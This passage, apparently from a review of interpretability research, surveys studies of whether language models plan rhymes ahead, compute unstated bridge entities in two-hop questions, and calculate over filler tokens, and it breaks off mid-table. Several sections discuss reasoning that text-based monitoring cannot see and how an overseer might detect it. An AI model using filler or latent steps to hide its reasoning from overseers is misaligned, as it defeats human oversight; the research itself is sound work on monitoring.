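Earlier researchers used only probes to look for later words. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used single activations from GPT-J-6B, an open model, to predict tokens at least two places ahead. At some layers, the predictions matched the model's output more than 48% of the time. The paper did not call this planning. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on a prompt's activations to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, before the model had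 written any of it. It concluded that the model was planning its response if the probes made non-trivial predictions.

Hanna and Ameisen object that a model which always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass such a test without planning. They also repeated one of the probing experiments, in which a model reads the first sentence of a children's story and continues it with a sentence that introduces an animal. A probe at the end of the prompt predicts which of four animals it will be. On Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, the probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every activation at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. That other animal appeared in fewer than 10% of the stories in every model, and most stories kept their original animal.

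So the probe had found information that the model barely used at that position. The patch covered only one token, so it could have left intact a plan spread over the rest of the prompt. Still, the stories do not look planned, since one introduces a "small, curious fox" with adjectives that would suit a cat just as well.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran probes and patching on the same rhyme task. As a control, they first trained probes on ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far better than the control probes did at that distance. They also beat probes on the words of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the accuracy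 gap between the newline and the first word of the second line grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In Qwen-3 and Meta's Llama-3, the gap was clear in the largest model but not in those up to 8B.

Ordinary text is a rather weak control for couplets, because the first line of a couplet limits which words can end the second. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe on the newline's activations could predict the rhyme well just because they contain a copy of that word's sound, even if the model never uses that copy later. Ma and Rui raise this possibility and test it with patching.

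### The newline in Gemma-3-27B

For the patching they wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The two words mean much the same, so a swap changes the rhyme while leaving the subject alone. They ran a model on one line of the pair, inserted the activation from the other line at a chosen layer and position, and counted how many second lines took the other rhyme. When they replaced all layers at once, the largest models gave these results:

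| Model | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could decode the rhyme at the newline in all three model families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information. In its early layers, patching the last word's activation at a single layer redirects the rhyme. Around layer 30 this stops working, and patching the newline starts to work instead, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. The other models take the rhyme from the last word at every depth.

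Ma and Rui traced this handover to a few attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, and each head weights earlier positions separately and copies different information. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attend from the newline to the last word. Replacing the outputs of the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect, but replacing the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of lines.

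To isolate the route more strictly, they first changed only the last word's activation and recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run, and 57% of the lines switched to the other rhyme. That is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole newline activation at the best layer. Inserting the outputs of random sets of heads had no effect.

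These rates come from only five prompt pairs. With 20 samples per pair, each single-layer rate is based on 100 lines, and the 63% rate has a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. The contrast between models is more reliable than the exact rates. Ma and Rui found the same contrast with steering vectors built from 100 lines per rhyme. *What's the plan?* supports this contrast too, reporting that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. It also reports a feature for -ight words in Gemma-2-9B that is active at the newline after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama-3.1 8B did not respond to the newline this way.

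However, the patching provides little evidence about backward planning. Ma and Rui counted endings but did not test whether the model had adapted the earlier words to fit them. Some of their prompts also supplied the opening of the second line, such as "when suddenly they", so the model chose fewer of the words leading up to the ending.

### Little preparation in the middle of the line

Hanna and Ameisen tested those middle words on a larger set of couplets. They had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had each smaller model add a second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting pairs that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

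The attribution graphs for the larger models show little sign of a plan while the model writes most of the second line. Features for a nearly finished line of verse then become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This brings the rhyme sound forward, and features for that sound promote a word that fits. Boosting the features for a nearly finished line made models above 0.6B rhyme more than two tokens early, which supports this account.

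The rhyme sound is available from the end of the first line, so the researchers intervened there. They multiplied the features for the original sound by −3 and inserted those for another sound at 7 times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets. The words in the middle of the second line also changed more than random sampling would explain.

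But the changed words did not suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines. Without steering, the model still ended the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan forward but show no strong backward planning, even at 14B parameters.

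They did find hints of planning over shorter distances. A few graphs of the 14B model contain a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that is active before the model writes "in the". When they boosted such features in children's stories, the model sometimes built a phrase around the word, such as "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

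### Small models that improvise

Gemma-2-2B's response to Haiku's couplet is an even clearer case of improvisation. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line about the carrot, and the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that met two criteria. First, the logit lens applied to the feature must rank the later word near the top. Second, subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later word from the text.

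No feature met the criterion for "habit". The features that promote the word mattered only at the last step, where cues for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined to select it. This result comes from only one prompt. The criterion also requires a feature for a particular word, so it would miss a model that planned the sound in advance but not the word, which the steering results suggest these models do.

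The same criterion did find planning in code. Of 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one planned case, the model sorts a list of pairs by their second item, which in Python means writing "[1]" near the end of the command. A feature for "1" is active several tokens earlier, before the model writes the comma that precedes the sorting rule. If the researchers suppress this feature, the model closes the bracket instead of writing the comma and never gives the sorting rule.

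Another case, in which the model has to compute a tetrahedral number, is much less convincing. The study traces the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the prompt. That word comes before the prompt names the kind of number, so the text up to that point doesn't determine the formula. Nainani and colleagues warn that some features respond to several unrelated things, and the feature at "find" may be one of them.

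Jacopin (2026) reports the most thorough negative result on small models in *Planning or Improvisation?*, after trying to reproduce the Haiku experiment on four open models with 0.6B to 2.6B parameters. In Haiku, injecting a feature for "green" at the newline had put that word at the end of the next line. Injecting a word's feature at the newline in the small models also had a strong effect, but in the wrong place. In one set of tests on Gemma-2-2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, while the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out."

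Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next token, so this test alone might have missed a plan. A patching test on Gemma-2-2B avoids this problem because it doesn't use features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the newline activations at every layer from one to the other. The fourth line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, against 4 without the patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected a switch in as few as 1.4% of lines. The activations at the two newlines differed, so they held some information about the preceding word, but that information had no measurable effect on the rhyme. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not a refutation of it.

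### How common is latent planning?

The studies of rhyme used different tests, and each reported its result as a finding about planning.

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | What they required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word or newline, whichever worked best | New rhyme, and a line that favours it | Planning in every model |
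| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, up to 70B | Last word and newline separately | New rhyme after a change at the newline | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Rhyme features at the end of the first line | New rhyme, and middle words that suit it better than the old ones did | New rhyme at 8B and 14B, little sign of better middle words |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Features for one later word, at any earlier position | Changes to the next token and a middle token, and loss of the later word | None on one couplet |
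| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Newline | New rhyme | None |

Much of the conflict is about the last word of the first line. Suppose a model reads "fright", writes most of the next line without choosing a rhyme, and then looks back at "fright" to find one. It has not planned anything, but changing the activation at "fright" will still change the rhyme, because the model finds a different sound when it looks back. Under the definition in *What's the plan?*, this can count as forward planning, since the activation encodes a property of the later word, its -ight sound. But "fright", which the model has already read, has the same sound. Ma and Rui see the same effect in their own data and say only that the model conditions on the rhyme word, so the studies agree on the facts here but differ in what they call planning.

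A newline has no sound of its own, so an effect there is more informative, but it doesn't prove planning either. Gemma-3-27B might copy the sound of "fright" to the newline, one or two tokens later, and retrieve it from there without having planned how the line will end. The evidence from Haiku is stronger because Haiku represented candidate words at the newline, and suppressing one of them changed the words leading up to the ending.

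The real disagreement is therefore about backward planning, including in some of the same models. *What's the plan?* finds that the middle of the line favours the coming rhyme in Qwen-3, as in every other family, while Hanna and Ameisen find almost no such preparation. The regeneration test is more sensitive because it removes the first line, which tells the model what to rhyme with. It is also easier to pass by accident, because the middle words may simply share a subject with the rhyme word. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, so their test could miss a slight preference for the new rhyme, but it should have picked up a strong one. A slight preference in the middle words would therefore be consistent with both results. Running both tests on the same lines would check this better than comparing the published rates.

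The steering is also in dispute. Jacopin points out that the vectors in *What's the plan?* range in length from 4 in Llama-3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma-2-2B, so a multiplier of 1.5 may steer one model weakly and another strongly. But a longer vector doesn't necessarily steer more strongly, because a vector made from a model's own activations grows with the size of those activations. Jacopin also reran the steering on three models and found that it halved the rate of rhyming in Llama-3.2 3B but raised it in Gemma-2-2B. The rerun may not have repeated the same experiment, though. It used a layer four-fifths of the way up, while *What's the plan?* describes a search for the best layer in each model, and at the last word the best layers were typically low.

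On present evidence, "universal" fairly describes the finding that a rhyme sound near the end of one line influences the end of the next. The word is too strong for latent planning in the full sense, where the model also chooses earlier words to suit the later one. The best evidence for that kind of planning in open models is still the choice of "an" to suit the next word, where the model plans one word ahead.

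Newer models may plan to a different extent, because the way a model is trained may affect how much it plans. Hanna and Ameisen note that in ordinary pretraining a network predicts each token of a human text and then continues from the correct one. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect its prediction of the next word. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it has written itself and has to continue from its own mistakes, which may create more pressure to plan. Results so far are mixed. In *What's the plan?*, models trained further to follow instructions scored higher on the rhyme measures than their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that base Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 of the improvised coding tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In Qwen-3, though, the base models were slightly better at choosing "an".

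## Finding the unstated middle step of a two-step question

The middle step of a two-step question may never appear in the text, unlike a planned rhyme, which the model eventually writes. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can write "Austin" straight away, and a reader cannot tell from the answer whether the model identified Texas first.

Researchers call each step a hop. A fact links two things by a relation r, so that r(e) = e′. The Dallas question uses two facts:

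r₁(Dallas) = Texas, where r₁ is "the state containing"

r₂(Texas) = Austin, where r₂ is "the capital of"

The answer to the question is r₂(r₁(Dallas)), and the inner value, Texas, is the bridge entity. A question with k hops composes k relations and has k − 1 bridge entities. This definition describes only the question, and a model may reach the right answer without computing the bridge entity.

### Three routes to "Austin"

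The model may take both steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. It may instead have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, which appear together in so much text that one name raises the probability of the other. Or it may guess Austin because the question asks for a state capital and Austin is a well-known one.

A simple way to tell these apart is to delete parts of the question. If the model still writes "Austin" after "the capital of the state is", it is probably guessing from the answer type. If it writes "Austin" after "the capital of Dallas is", the association between Dallas and Austin may be enough. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used both deletions as filters on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". It dropped a question if the model also answered "Yoko Ono" without the song's title, or without the words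 "the performer of". The second filter can wrongly drop a question, because a model might treat "the capital of Dallas" as a clumsy way of asking about Texas and take both steps anyway. Both filters would also wrongly keep a question if the model had memorised the whole sentence about Dallas.

Invented facts give a stricter control. Suppose researchers train a model on the statement that a made-up town is in Texas. If the model can then name the capital of the state containing that town, it cannot have memorised the link between the town and Austin, because no earlier text contains it. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used this design with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, which is firm evidence of two steps, but they failed to combine two invented facts.

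Researchers can also swap Texas for California inside the model. Its answer should then change from "Austin" to "Sacramento" if it takes both steps, and stay the same if it relies on an association or a guess.

### Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues made this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They first built an attribution graph, as they did for the rhyming couplet. In one branch, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. In a parallel branch, features for the word "capital" activate features that push the model to name a capital. Together, the two branches raise the score of "Austin". The graph also has an edge from the Dallas features directly to the features promoting "Austin". Haiku therefore seems to use both the direct association between Dallas and Austin and the two steps through Texas in the same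 forward pass.

Experiments on Haiku itself confirmed that the branches are separate. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those for naming a capital, and the model wrote the capital of some other state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it write something that was not a capital.

The California features for the swap came from the same question asked about Oakland. Suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating the California features in their place made the model answer "Sacramento". Replacements that were not US states also changed the answer, but some had to be activated more strongly.

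The swap rules out the possibility that the model has only the association. It does not show how much each route contributes without intervention, because a strong enough push towards California might produce "Sacramento" even if the model normally relied mostly on the association. The test also covers only one question, which the researchers chose as an introductory example.

### Early counts with the logit lens

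Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had earlier looked for both hops across 45,595 questions of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their readout was the logit lens, applied where the description of the bridge entity ends, which in the Dallas question is the word "Dallas". If x is the activation there at some layer, the score for recalling Texas is

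EntRec(x) = log p(Texas | x)

where p is the probability that the lens gives to the first token of the name.

To test the first hop, they changed the question so that it no longer described the bridge entity, as replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" would do when the bridge entity is Texas. They then checked whether the bridge entity scored higher with the original question. At the best layer, it did in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

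For the second hop, they nudged the activation in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

x̂ = x + α∇EntRec(x)

They then checked whether a small increase in α brought the model's probabilities for the next token closer to those it gives after "The capital of Texas is". This happened in 64% of cases for the 7B model and 61% for the 70B model. Larger models recalled the bridge entity more reliably but were no better at using it. The result also depended heavily on the type of question. For 12 of the 52 types, the 70B model passed both tests in more than 64% of cases.

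The second test is weak because it records only the direction of a very small change. A success therefore does not mean that stronger recall of Texas would have changed the answer.

### When Texas comes too late

Biran and colleagues used a readout method called Patchscopes. It copies an activation into a separate prompt, which lists a few names with short descriptions and ends in the placeholder "x". The model then continues the text by describing what the copied activation represents. This method can produce names that are several tokens long, and it works in early layers, where the logit lens often fails.

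The study built 82,020 two-hop questions and filtered them separately for each of six models. It then kept two samples per model, each with roughly 170 to 660 questions. One sample contains questions the model answered correctly, and the other contains questions it got wrong even though it answered each hop correctly on its own.

| Model | Layers | Bridge decoded, right answers | Bridge decoded, wrong answers | Average first layer, bridge then answer | Wrong answers a later-to-earlier patch could fix |
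|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 41% | 8.9, 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 48% | 7.7, 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 46% | 8.9, 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 57% | 27.1, 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 78% | 5.4, 14.1 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 61% | 5.0, 13.5 | 62% |

The bridge rates are for the position of "Dallas", and the answer layers are for the final word of the question. Both are averaged over correct answers. In every model, the bridge entity becomes decodable before the answer, on average. The researchers also blocked attention from "Dallas" to the final word, seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity at the final word. At least one of their checks detected information moving between the two positions in 78% to 97% of correct answers.

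This order suggests that a model that has learned both facts may still fail because it identifies Texas too late in the layers to use it. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching. They recorded an activation at a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and let the forward pass continue, so that the information about Texas would pass through the layers that need it. Depending on the model and the position, this could correct 32% to 66% of the wrong answers.

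Those rates rest on a lenient criterion. A case counted as corrected if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs. With that many attempts, some successes may be luck, and nobody could pick the right pair without already knowing the answer. The successes do fit the explanation, at least in LLaMA 2 13B, where patches at the final word worked best from upper layers into lower ones. But the delay did not appear in every model. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 11.9 on average in wrong answers, three layers later than in right ones, while in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier in wrong answers.

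### Removing the shortcuts

The shortcut filters in *Hopping Too Late* removed 10% to 14% of the questions. Shortcuts could account for a much larger share of the right answers, because that percentage is of all questions, including the many that a model gets wrong.

A 2025 follow-up to the LLaMA-2 study, by the same five researchers, set stricter requirements for testing whether a model finds the middle step. One of its examples asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could give that answer just because text about Johansson often mentions the country. A good control must therefore account for which names appear together in the training text, as well as how the question is worded.

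*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that accuracy in this later study fell by nearly a factor of three without direct shortcuts. The 2025 study also used Patchscopes and found that models formed a representation of the bridge entity when they reasoned, but not on questions prone to shortcuts.

Newer models do better on questions that are hard to answer by association. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro, which had to answer immediately without a chain of thought, got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, but did better than the later Opus 4.5.

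Smaller models can fail to combine two facts without writing out the middle step, even when the prompt supplies both facts. In a test from *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt gives three people's birth years and states that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. After training on a trillion tokens, no model with 8 billion parameters reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, though the largest runs showed a first sign of the ability.

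### Moving a country between two kinds of question

If copying an activation vector from the Oakland question makes the model answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas question, the vector may have contained California or may already have contained "Sacramento". *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by taking the vector from a question that calls for a different type of answer.

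Its main test used geography puzzles such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa,", which Gemma-2-27B should continue with "Ottawa". The bridge entity, Canada, does not appear in the prompt, and the model has to infer from the examples that it should name the capital. The puzzles covered more than 40 countries and used more than 400 each of cities, universities and landmarks as starting names. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model answered most puzzles correctly.

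The researchers gave the model one puzzle that asked for a country's telephone code and another that asked for a capital. They copied the output of two attention heads in layer 24, at the last token, from the first run into the second. In one such experiment, with universities in the first puzzle and cities in the second, the capital of the first puzzle's country became the model's top answer more than 40% of the time. It reached the top ten at least 73% of the time, compared with a typical rank in the hundreds or thousands without the copied output.

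The vector very probably contained the country, since a telephone code would not help the model name a capital. The outputs of these heads also suggest that the vector contained the country rather than the university, from which later layers could have found both the country and its capital. The outputs were similar for puzzles about the same country and differed between countries, whether the puzzle started from a city, a university or a landmark.

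A model can represent a bridge entity and make little use of it. With only two examples in the prompt, the outputs of these same heads already differed noticeably from country to country, but patching them had little effect on the answer. The smaller Gemma-2-2B had a weaker, noisier version of the mechanism and was much less accurate.

### Does the first hop always come first?

Pan and colleagues describe reasoning inside a forward pass as happening in stages, with intermediate results computed layer by layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a clear example. In a model trained for the study, the logit lens shows strong evidence of the bridge entity by layer 5, which the researchers identify as the transition between the hops. But a model trained specifically on such questions may show more distinct stages than one trained on ordinary text.

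Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the staged picture in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on two-, three- and four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark, keeping only those where the model answered both the full question and each individual hop correctly. This left 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama 3. They then used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity could be decoded. In some questions, the final answer was decodable at an earlier layer than the first bridge entity, which they call layer-order inversion.

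| Hops (Llama 3 8B) | Average first layer, first bridge entity | Average first layer, answer | Questions where the answer came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of 258 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of 185 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of 116 |

The two-hop averages agree with Biran and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two hops, but by their own count 37% of individual questions are inverted. Some of these inversions may be noise. Patchscopes sometimes produces random names from early layers, often common ones such as countries and cities, and a single chance match is enough to set the first layer for an entity. Some questions would therefore appear inverted even if the model worked through all of them in order.

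The evidence is strongest for four-hop questions in Llama 3, where the inversion remains after the researchers filter for noise, though one filter reduces the gap between the averages to about 0.2 layers. In GPT-J, the answer to a four-hop question appeared in the expected order, about four layers after the first bridge entity on average. The comparison also uses two different positions, because the researchers looked for the first bridge entity at the starting name, such as "Dallas", and for the answer at the last word, where the model has read the whole question.

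To explain the early answers, Liu and colleagues treat the output as a mixture of routes. For the Dallas question, their formula becomes

P(Austin) ≈ P(steps) × P(Texas | Dallas) × P(Austin | Texas) + P(direct) × P(Austin | direct)

plus a term for any other routes. "Steps" is the two-hop route and "direct" is an immediate recall of the answer, which they compare to intuition. The first term shrinks as hops are added. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, two steps succeed together 64% of the time and four steps only 41%. Because the sample contains only right answers, direct recall will tend to make up more of it as questions get longer. The rise in inversions may therefore show that more of the long questions were answered by shortcuts, and it is compatible with ordered steps wherever the model does reason.

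Their causal test supports this reading for the weaker model. They replaced single activations with those from a run with noise added to the starting name, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, early-layer changes at the last words of the question lowered that probability more than changes at the starting name. In Llama 3 8B, changes at the last words had much less effect than changes at the starting name, as expected if the answer depends mainly on steps that begin at the name.

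Back-patching may help because it gives a late bridge entity another chance to be used, as Biran and colleagues argue, or because it strengthens direct recall of the answer, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Swapping the bridge entity in the patched run could distinguish the two explanations, because only the first predicts that the answer would change to match the new entity. On two-hop questions, the model usually seems to resolve the first hop first, but the order in longer chains is still an open question.

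### What a decoded "Texas" is worth

A detector that finds "Texas" at the word "Dallas" may have found only an association, because a model might represent the state whenever it reads the city's name, whatever the sentence is about. A useful control keeps the name and changes the relation. Yang and colleagues did this by replacing "the singer of 'Superstition'" with "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". At the best layer, the original wording gave stronger recall of the singer in 63% of cases for the 7B model and 76% for the 70B model. In the remaining cases, recall was at least as strong with the altered wording, which did not call for the singer.

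A model may represent the bridge entity that a question requires and still not use it. In LLaMA 3 8B, Patchscopes decoded the entity equally often for right and wrong answers (46%). Finding "Texas" there would show that the model had probably completed the first hop, but would not help an overseer predict whether it could complete the second. At the last word of the question, the difference was a little larger, with 37% for right answers and 25% for wrong ones.

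The detector's finding is much better supported if replacing the model's representation of "Texas" with one of "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", especially when the replacement comes from a question with a different type of answer. An overseer can run this test by rerunning a stored prompt. The test shows only what the model can do with the representation, so the overseer should also suppress "Texas" without replacing it. If the model still answers "Austin", it had another way to reach the answer that was sufficient without "Texas".

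Failing to find "Texas" is only weak evidence that the model skipped the middle step. Patchscopes missed the bridge entity at the expected position in 25% to 54% of correct answers, even after filtering for shortcuts. Some of those answers may have come from shortcuts that the filters let through. In others, the model may have stored the bridge entity at another position or in a form that the readout could not translate.

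The model may also have computed the answer without a separate middle step. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found that models solve some two-hop tasks through the intermediate value and others directly, with no readily detectable trace of that value. They tend to solve a task directly when a simple shift leads from the vectors for the starting names to those for the answers. For example, if Dallas and Austin differed by roughly the same vector as Oakland and Sacramento, a model could learn that shift and apply it to a new city. It would then be computing the answer rather than recalling a memorised pair, but a detector that looked for the middle step, such as Texas for Dallas, would miss the computation.

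The researchers also wrote the questions themselves, so they knew that the missing word was "Texas" and could score a readout by whether it appeared. An overseer often couldn't do this, because nobody knows the middle step in advance when a model works silently on an unfamiliar task.

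## Decoding calculations done over filler tokens

Some models calculate while processing filler tokens, such as a row of dots, before they answer. An overseer can't learn the intermediate steps from the text, but on simple tasks, a readout that takes fairly little compute recovers much of the calculation from the model's activations.

### Early failures to benefit from filler

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. The longest strings were as long as the longest chain of thought they had sampled for the question. The extra positions alone did not raise the model's accuracy, which dropped slightly on some tasks.

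Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can be more accurate with filler tokens. They trained a model with four layers and 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM, which asks whether any three digit strings in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum is kept. The strings 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in zero. On lists of 12 strings, the model scored 100% with dots before its answer and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

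The puzzle suits filler tokens because the work splits into independent parts. The model can add 75 and 22 at one dot and 75 and 13 at another, then look in the next layer for a third string that completes each pair. At the answer position, it only has to check whether any pair has a match. More dots let the model test more pairs but don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, so Pfau and colleagues do not expect filler to help with problems that need many steps in sequence, such as working out whether a path connects two points in a large network.

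The model learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums. When trained on dots alone, it scored about 71% on lists of 14 strings, no better than without dots. It also did not learn to use the dots from examples in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in most reasoning that people write down. Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

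### Gains without special training

Larger models have since begun to benefit from filler tokens without being trained on them. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 34% on three-hop questions when Ryan Greenblatt added 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on) after the question. Without them it scored 18%, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026).

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication and from 46% to 57% on nested arithmetic, while some other models gained nothing on either. The effect also depended on the type of filler. For Qwen3-235B on multiplication, the fillers that lowered accuracy most when the prompt had no worked examples raised it most when the prompt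 had ten. All the fillers had about the same number of tokens, so extra room for computation cannot fully explain the effect.

In the same study, the researchers also told Opus 4.5 to write "N/A" instead of the product whenever the product was odd. With filler, the model did so for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5% without it, and it multiplied as accurately as before on the rest. A model can therefore use filler for a side task that is not visible in the filler. But this side task was easy, since a product is odd only if both numbers are, and the researchers had asked for it openly.

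### Four tasks in two open models

Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, open Chinese models with 671 billion and about 1 trillion parameters. In each prompt, they instructed the model to answer immediately and gave it five worked examples, which included filler whenever the question did. The table gives accuracy without filler, then with it.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
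|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% to 72% | – |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| Letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
| System of equations | 2 × cad − 29, where cad = 2 × bec − 21 and bec = 50 | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

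In the system of equations, the model has to get from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129, while ignoring other variables that play no part. It needs no recalled facts. (Kimi K2 received a slightly easier version.)

The largest gain comes on a task with dependent steps, probably because filler makes the chain of steps more reliable rather than longer. Perhaps the model works on the chain at several positions at once, which could help even if filler adds only parallel work. DeepSeek V3 already solved 31% of these questions without filler, so the whole chain can fit into its layers. The activations fit this explanation. With 25 dots, the values in the chain appear across the filler in the same layer order as at the answer position without filler. When the model writes out its reasoning instead, each value appears just before the model writes it.

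On two facts, more of DeepSeek V3's answers changed than its small net gain suggests. With counting filler, 135 of 1,500 answers went from wrong to right, while a smaller number went from right to wrong. Not all large models benefit from filler. Qwen 3 480B improved by four percentage points on the letter task and not at all on addition.

Filler before the question gave no gain, as one would expect if the model uses the dots to work on a question it has already read. In most of these tests the researchers supplied the filler, but a model reasoning this way in ordinary use would have to write its own. They therefore suppressed the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in text, and asked it to write the filler itself. It followed the format in 71% of 1,300 attempts. In the attempts that followed the format, its accuracy on systems of equations was 29% without filler,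 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens.

### From the question to the dots to the answer

In DeepSeek V3, the answer position gives most of its attention to the instructions and worked examples. Without filler, the share that goes to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share drops to 3–4%, and the filler receives 13% if there are 10 dots and 18% if there are 100. The filler positions attend to the question and to earlier filler. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay that passes information from the question to the filler and then to the answer.

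Attention weights show which earlier positions a position attends to, but not what information it gets from them or whether the answer depends on that information. Baherwani and colleagues found that counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication without worked examples from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, accuracy was still 60.7%. Those positions could not have processed or relayed information from the question, so the filler may have helped by shifting the answer's position or spreading its attention differently. A gain in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a model calculates over filler. For DeepSeek V3, the evidence comes from finding the calculation in its activations.

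### Where 74, 6 and 80 appear

Tungsten has atomic number 74 and carbon has 6, so a model that adds them should represent 74, 6 and then 80. Brauer and colleagues looked for such values by applying the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They counted how often the top-ranked number was exactly the first addend, the second addend or the sum. These are the best results over the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots:

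| Value | In the tungsten question | Where it decodes best | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First addend | 74 | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
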